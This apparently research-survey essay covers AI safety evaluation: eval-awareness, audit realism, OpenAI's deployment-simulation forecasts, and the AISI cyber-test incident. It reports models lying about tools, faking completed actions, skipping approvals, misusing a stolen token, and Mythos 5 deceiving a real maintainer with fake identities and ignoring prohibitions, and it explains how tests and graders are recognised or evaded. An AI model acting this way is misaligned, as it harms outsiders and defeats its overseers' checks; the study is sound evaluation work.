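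A larger comparison at OpenAI suggests that such hints do matter. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. All six models studied also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work, with the largest gaps in models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety warning for a test of persistence might push on when it would have stopped for a real customer, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

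Other experiments edit the model's reasoning. Apollo Research deleted passages in which a model recognised that it was being tested, then let it continue, and its covert behaviour increased. When the researchers inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them, covert behaviour fell. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the effects were clear but incomplete, perhaps because deleting the words did not remove the model's underlying belief that it was being tested.

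Researchers can alter a model's activations to study beliefs it does not write down. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness inside Mythos Preview and studied the effects of suppressing the relevant activity. This intervention is more direct, but it may disturb other things too. A drop in good behaviour is convincing evidence that the awareness mattered only if an equally strong but irrelevant change to the activations does not produce the same drop.

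### Making an audit harder to recognise

Researchers can also weaken the belief by improving the setting. In a September 2026 paper, Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two ways to do this with Petri.

In *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises it, and another copy of the tested model picks the more realistic of the draft and the revision. In the main experiments, the auditor did this with four drafts, revising each twice, and the four winning versions were then compared in pairs until one was left. The auditor repeated this procedure on every turn.

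To measure success, the team showed the tested model a complete audit alongside a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit, so 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart.

| Tested model | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
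| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The second technique, DISH, goes further than AISI's scaffold by running the tested model inside the real Claude Code or a rival's equivalent. It intercepts the traffic so that the auditor can still control what the model sees. In coding scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 0.1 to 3 per cent, but the gains for three other models were too small to be statistically significant. Using both techniques gave the best result for every model.

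Refinement made the audits longer and more gradual, with less pressure and less obvious wrongdoing. These changes suggest what gives an audit away. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no person it could turn to. That combination resembles the blackmail office. It never occurred in the refined audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

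With greater realism, scores for concerning behaviour fell for GPT-5.5 but rose for the other three models. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a harmful purpose was stated openly in an audit, but went along with similar harm in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. In long jobs, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken and skipped required approvals. The standard audits would have missed some of these failures.

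The method also has drawbacks. As audits became more realistic, they drifted away from the behaviour they were supposed to test. The score for how well GPT-5.5's audits kept to their purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because GPT-5.5 seldom took that purpose into account in its criticisms. Testers who only want to find failures would do better to use the same amount of computing on longer audits with many branches, which elicited more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. The method also relies on the tested model to identify what looks fake. If a model concealed clues it noticed, they could remain in the audits, though the team saw no sign of this.

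Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated AISI's check on ordinary tasks, starting audits from the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Neither technique alone reached a 20 per cent win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The pre-release Opus 4.5's 62 per cent accuracy in AISI's test is equivalent to a win rate of 38 per cent. The transcripts and scaffolds differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but AISI's success in removing environmental clues may not have lasted beyond the models it first tested.

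### Whether a realistic test can contain a rare temptation

Making a simulation more realistic does not remove clues in the task itself. Suppose a model works through a million sessions, of which 1,000 are tests that each contain a chance to sabotage safety research. If one in 10,000 real sessions also contains such a chance, about 100 real sessions do. A model that encounters such a chance is therefore in a test about 91 per cent of the time, even if the simulation is perfect. Adding thousands of harmless tests would not lower this figure, because tests with a chance to sabotage the research would still outnumber real sessions with one by ten to one.

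Souly and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the same tasks would raise the same suspicion if they came up in deployment, so the test would still be a reasonable guide. Models do sometimes suspect that a real situation is a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Mythos 5 argued that a real software maintainer was a planted target.

This answer works only if the environment contains no clues that it is simulated. In the example, a model that relied on the task alone would be equally suspicious in the 1,000 tests and the 100 real sessions, but a model that also noticed fake tool results could behave well in the tests and badly in the real sessions. Clues in the environment are therefore more damaging than clues in the task, which makes the low win rates for newer models a more serious problem than their ability to recognise a sabotage scenario. To check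 how serious it is, researchers need to compare simulated safety research with real safety research. Ahlqvist and colleagues have collected 20 real transcripts for this purpose.

Reducing the nudges in a test also makes its results harder to interpret. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini agents' measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when environments were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. The nudges may have caused most of the earlier sabotage, in which case the lower figure is the better guide to deployment. Or the realistic tests may have offered fewer real opportunities for sabotage. Testers can tell these explanations apart only by checking that each session still contained a usable opportunity and that the model noticed it.

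Some temptations are common enough that a test can include them without looking odd, such as the chance to skip an approval or exaggerate what the agent has done. Opportunities to sabotage safety research will also become less suspicious as companies give agents more of that work. For temptations that remain rare, a clean result is good evidence about deployment only if researchers can also show that the model behaves the same way when it believes the situation is real. When researchers replay real conversations, models suspect a test about as often as they do in ordinary use, but few of those conversations contain a chance to sabotage anything.

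## Replaying real conversations to forecast misbehaviour

For the simulated coding job, one language model had to invent colleagues, files and results convincing enough to fool another. OpenAI has tried using real conversations instead. Before releasing its next model, it takes chats that people had with the current one, deletes the last answer in each, and has the next model write a new one. The aim is to predict how often a certain kind of misbehaviour will appear after release, for example in 20 of every 100,000 answers.

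OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests it on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

### From a chat to a forecast

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The method has five steps.

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying information.
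2. They cut each conversation just after the sampled message. The part they keep, called the *prefix*, includes GPT-5.2's earlier answers.
3. GPT-5.4 writes the next answer.
4. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model then checks every answer against a fixed list of categories. The share it flags in each category is the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
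5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misreporting what a tool returned.

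The key is as simple as a key can be, because the rate in the replay is the forecast for real use. OpenAI's older Challenging Prompts test, which consists of real prompts that earlier models handled badly, needs a more complicated one. To turn its scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

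The line's two parameters are fitted to only three points, and its predictions are unreliable when a model does unusually well. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 answers. The replay predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

### The transport formula

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal inference, worked out the conditions under which a result from one population carries over to another. In its simplest form, their transport formula is

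target rate = Σ (failure rate in context c) × (share of context c in the target)

where the sum runs over all the contexts, c.

Suppose a model answers dishonestly in 0.1 per cent of casual chats and 2 per cent of conversations where a tool has failed. A test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05 per cent. If 90 per cent of real conversations are casual chats and 10 per cent involve a failed tool, the real rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 per cent. The test's overall rate is more than three times the real one, even though it measured the rate of dishonesty correctly for each kind of conversation.

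Applying the formula to an invented test requires listing every context that affects the model's behaviour and finding out how common each is. A random sample of real conversations makes this unnecessary because it contains the contexts in roughly their real proportions, including ones no test designer would have thought of.

The formula assumes that the failure rate within each context is the same in the test as in the target. If real tools fail in more confusing ways than the test's tools, and the model then answers dishonestly 4 per cent of the time instead of 2, the real total is 0.49 per cent, and reweighting the contexts cannot correct for the difference. A replay therefore has to reproduce the real conditions in which the model answers. It also assumes that people will use the new model for much the same things as the old one, since all the prefixes come from the old model's users.

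### How the forecasts turned out

OpenAI's researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 and applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases. They first tested whether it could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the categories of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts also covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Across all categories, the replay predicted the direction of such changes correctly about 84 per cent of the time.

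Three of the six errors made by Challenging Prompts, the older test, concerned extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. A test that has no failures left to detect has a real weakness, but with only 13 cases, the gap between the methods is less certain than the 92 and 54 per cent suggest. When small changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

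Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to remain common.

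The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. These are some of them, per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
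| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would forecast better than assuming nothing would change, which takes much less work. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about 66 per cent of the time. The replay's misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on lying about tools.

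The replay forecast was closer to the real rate than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the eleven categories where the real rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it moved less. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most to a decision about release, which is true, but the developer has only the forecasts and doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. In eight categories, the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

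Of the four kinds of claim, replay so far supports comparative claims better than rate claims. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were much too low, but together they implied hardly any change, and the real rate rose by only 13 per cent. The replay understated harassment about equally for both models, so most of the error cancelled out when the two were compared. OpenAI adopted this comparative approach for its next models.

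The timing of the forecasts also affects how strong the evidence is. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts method. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was.

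The replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting rates had a p-value of 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers say the last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts were made before release, and their advantage could easily have been chance. The April forecasts were still made without knowledge of the outcome, so they are reasonable evidence about the improved method, but not about what OpenAI could have known when it decided to release the model.

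### A 21-fold miss and its causes

*Calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

An error like this could occur because GPT-5.4's users asked for different things than the users in the replayed conversations, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. The forecast assumed that neither was the case. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations.

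| Comparison | What differs | Error it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | The environment | Environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The source of the prefixes | Conversation mix |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both | Full forecast error |

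The first comparison checks the method on a case where the true answer is known, as Froude did by towing HMS *Greyhound*.

The two errors can partly cancel. As an invented example, suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, but a replay on the model's own conversations gives 10 because the environment is wrong. If the older conversations provoke the behaviour more often, a replay on those might give 15. The forecast would then be closer to the real rate, even though the environment was just as wrong.

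For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a replay environment more directly than they can control what users will ask in future.

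The mix of conversations still matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from a later version of the method. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the dishonesty categories. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, the replay predicted about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 produced and about 40 per cent fewer bad responses on mental health. No calculator hacking appeared in the replay. How reassuring that is depends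 on whether the improved method would reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it, which the earlier version failed to do.

OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after that model's release, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. A developer that rebuilds its simulation for every release, even to improve it, has to start its track record again. The towing tanks' correlation allowances are useful because testers apply the same procedure to ship after ship. One remedy would be to run the old version of the simulation alongside the new one for a release or two.

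### Looking for misbehaviour nobody has listed

The audit in the fourth step is meant to catch new kinds of misbehaviour, which have no earlier rate to compare against. Its only known success is calculator hacking. The researchers ran the audit retrospectively on a replay of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have revealed this behaviour before release. OpenAI knows of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

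For GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of real answers. An audit of roughly 700,000 conversations found none. A behaviour occurring at that rate should have appeared about 20 times in the sample, and the researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is the one retrospective success, which involved a fairly common behaviour. A subtle form of deception could appear ten times and go undetected.

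### Whether models notice the replay

A replayed conversation contains few signs of a test, because a real person wrote the user's messages. The researchers measured this by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*.

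| Measure | Real use | Replay | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The standard tests ranged from coding problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. Their format made them recognisable as tests, for instance through exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

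On the second measure, GPT-5.2 mentioned a test less often in the replay than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last looked at it, and that such surprises are more common in real use than in a replay without simulated tools. If so, the lower figure is a small sign that the replay environment was unrealistic.

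### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one job, and each result depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. It is often impossible to recreate their original state exactly. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harms that the test is supposed to predict, such as leaked data or deleted files.

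OpenAI's answer is to have another language model, the *tool simulator*, write the results. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original conversation, so that a tool call identical to one in the record can get the identical result, including any failure that occurred at the time
- A copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in which the simulator can run commands
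- A database of past tool calls and the results they returned
- Access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time, about chance, with all four. That is far higher than the win rates in the invented audits of the previous section, but the task was easier for the simulator because everything before the final turn was real. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own work with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original records.

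OpenAI then used the method to compare newer models, and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. The company saw increases of similar size when its own staff began using the model. This agreement is useful evidence from outside chat, but some of the prefixes came from staff using an early version of the same model, so the forecast was not based purely on the previous model's work.

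OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a 53 per cent drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for credentials more often. In one case, when asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

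Astra's results also weaken the claim that models cannot tell a replay from real work. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. Those records came from a mixture of models, so some of the difference may reflect a tendency in Astra to suspect tests in any setting. OpenAI gives more weight to the realism test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This filter would miss any tasks in which Astra suspected a test but did not mention it in its reasoning.

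### Public conversations as a substitute

Only a developer can replay its users' private chats. Outside auditors need another source, and OpenAI's researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had newer models write a new final reply for each of 100,000 of these conversations.

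Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from OpenAI's recent data, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. They were right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that replaying the WildChat conversations brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. The old conversations contained no calculator hacking to copy, so the behaviour came from GPT-5.1 itself.

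Forecasts based on WildChat are poor for work that has changed since 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found forecasting errors about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. In terms of the transport formula, contexts that are now common make up almost none of the sample.

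Auditors also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders rely on to detect dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the dishonesty categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. A grader that sees only a confident answer has little chance of detecting the model's doubts, and the error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

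Anyone can use public data to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned in the responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising because one method uses everyday chats and the other uses attempted deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conduct may predict high-stakes conduct, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as overconfidence. They do not know which is right. If the second explanation is right, the rankings would mislead an auditor who wants to learn about sabotage, because neither would measure it.

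### What old conversations leave out

People bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, and the old conversations don't include them. Suppose that in the earlier example, 5 per cent of the new model's use is a task that nobody gave the old one, and the model fails at it 10 per cent of the time. If the other two contexts shrink in proportion, the real failure rate rises from 0.29 to about 0.78 per cent, but the replay still predicts 0.29. The same problem arises when a company gives a model new powers, such as control of a browser or access to a user's email. OpenAI warns that good results across the GPT-5 series do not show that the method would still work after a large change of this kind.

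The ChatGPT studies left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software that connects to the model directly, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If people keep their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, the forecasts do not cover those questions. The replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show how a user would react or whether a small deception would grow over later messages. However, in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

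Replaying conversations is unlikely to catch rare disasters. OpenAI says the method is limited to behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this with weights, as testers of self-driving cars do. That would help find rare failures that old conversations can provoke, but not failures that only a new ability makes possible. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming for rare, severe risks.

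All the rates also depend on the grader. When a behaviour is uncommon, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If 10 answers in 100,000 are bad and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000, about half its flags are mistakes. Checking the forecast after release will not reveal these false alarms or any missed cases, because the same grader produces both figures. If a model lies about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 answers and the grader catches half, the forecast and the measured rate will both be 100 per 100,000, so the forecast will look accurate even though both figures miss half the lies.

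The danger is greater when a new model's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. If the new model lies as often but the grader catches a quarter of the lies instead of half, the forecast will show that lying has halved, and real traffic will appear to confirm it. To detect this error, researchers would need evidence that does not depend on the model's reasoning, such as a record of what its tools returned, to compare with what it told the user.

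## When the people in the test were real

OpenAI's replays keep an agent away from live systems by simulating its tools. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents with access to the live internet, and some of the agents targeted people who had nothing to do with the test.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data called the flag. Seven models made 122 attempts between them. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that reached real people and organisations outside the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

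In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

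### How the test differed from ordinary use

| Condition | Why AISI chose it |
|---|---|
| The agent's job was to attack a network | To measure the model's skill at cyberattacks |
| Open access to the internet | To match what a capable human attacker would have, and let the agent download tools |
| Developers' misuse filters switched off | To see the model's full ability |
| No instruction against deceiving people or misusing the internet | AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training |
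| Some prompts implied that no permitted solution existed | AISI did not choose this, which was a mistake in the set-up |

The missing filters were a distortion, since AISI removed them on purpose. The faulty prompts were an accidental mismatch, and probably an important one, because AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed. Internet access was closer to a similarity, since many deployed agents have it too.

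Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent, included unsanctioned actions. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent, but they were not fully so, because one agent left accounts and written instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. The rate applies only to this job under these conditions, and UK AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

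The existence claim is much stronger here because an agent tried to deceive a real stranger. In the blackmail experiment the executive was fictional, so readers had to infer how the model would treat a real one.

### A mistake or an excuse

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. It treated the developers on the code-sharing site GitHub this way even though it reasoned that the site itself was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

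If this was an honest mistake, the attack is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 treats people it knows are real, and clearer instructions might prevent another. If Mythos 5 reached the conclusion because it needed a reason to continue, it could do the same in deployment whenever a harmful shortcut looked useful.

A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks its victims are imaginary. The designers of the simulated coding job worried about the opposite bias, that a model would behave better if it suspected a test.

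### Sixteen pieces of evidence

To find out whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5, AISI replayed the attack in simulation. An agent on a long job periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Some were indirect, such as the age of the maintainer's account. Others were explicit statements that the attack would affect real people, or that it would not help the agent reach the flag.

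The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations per model at each of nine levels of evidence, from none to all 16 pieces.

With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it carried on with the attack in every run. Carrying on meant preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action against the maintainer.

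AISI also tried adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but any attack after an explicit prohibition is worrying. The prohibition did stop the attack in the other 22 runs, while the evidence alone had never stopped it. AISI notes that such instructions would often come from the user or the developer, not from the agent's own summary, and Mythos 5 might then follow them more reliably.

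Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent for the others. Every model except Mythos 5 was continuing an attack that a different model had begun, so the results are better evidence of whether these models would stop an attack than of whether they would start one.

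### Reasons that all point one way

AISI identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that a proper exercise would never allow an attack on a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. In some answers it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

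Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. AISI found no clearly invalid argument for the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack continued. Yet a grading model judged that the new evidence pointed against a link with the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported one in only 1. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and thinks the likely motive was to finish the task.

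Another possible explanation for the bias is that AI models, which do much of their training in simulated environments, assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, whether or not that assumption suits them. Anthropic raises this possibility in its study of its own incidents, but the study also provides some evidence that this is not the full explanation.

### Told that there was no internet

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's test, where internet access was deliberate, with incidents in which Anthropic's models got online through a mistake in a partner's set-up. Anthropic examined four of these incidents in September. In each, the prompt said the model had no internet access, so the models had more reason than AISI's agents to assume that whatever they reached was simulated.

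| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside company's system | Simulated, until it recognised the company's name and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
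| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task | Part of the exercise |

The last two models did not need to believe they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, assuming it had permission. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case from Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI. OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company.

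Anthropic tested which belief mattered for Opus 4.7 by replaying the incident with small changes. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition from the user cut it to zero. This suggests that Opus 4.7 would have respected a boundary it knew about, though it had done almost nothing to find out whether there was one.

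Mythos 5 responded differently. Researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way, with no significant difference. Its stated belief therefore does not seem to have driven the attack. The blackmail study lacked this kind of experiment, in which researchers change what the model says it believes and check whether its conduct changes.

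Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted its evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its actions. If Mythos 5 had a general habit of assuming it was in a simulation, that habit would have affected the copies too. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the copies had not seen the earlier signs of an exercise, but those signs hardly justify so large a gap.

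Mythos 5 could still respond to a plain enough statement. When it was told unambiguously in one line that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns after it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It may explain why one line worked here when 16 pieces of evidence failed in AISI's replay, since AISI put its evidence inside a long summary that also contained the plan of attack.

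In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now thinks that conclusion was too strong to draw from the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

### A simulation about simulations

All these replays are awkward to interpret because a model that says the people are simulated is right. Mythos 5 was wrong when it said this about the maintainer in July, but it was right in AISI's replay, where no real maintainer would receive the code and another model invented every response. AISI can still call an argument invalid if it would be equally bad in a real setting. But a model might also attack because it noticed a good reason for doubt, such as an implausible response from a website.

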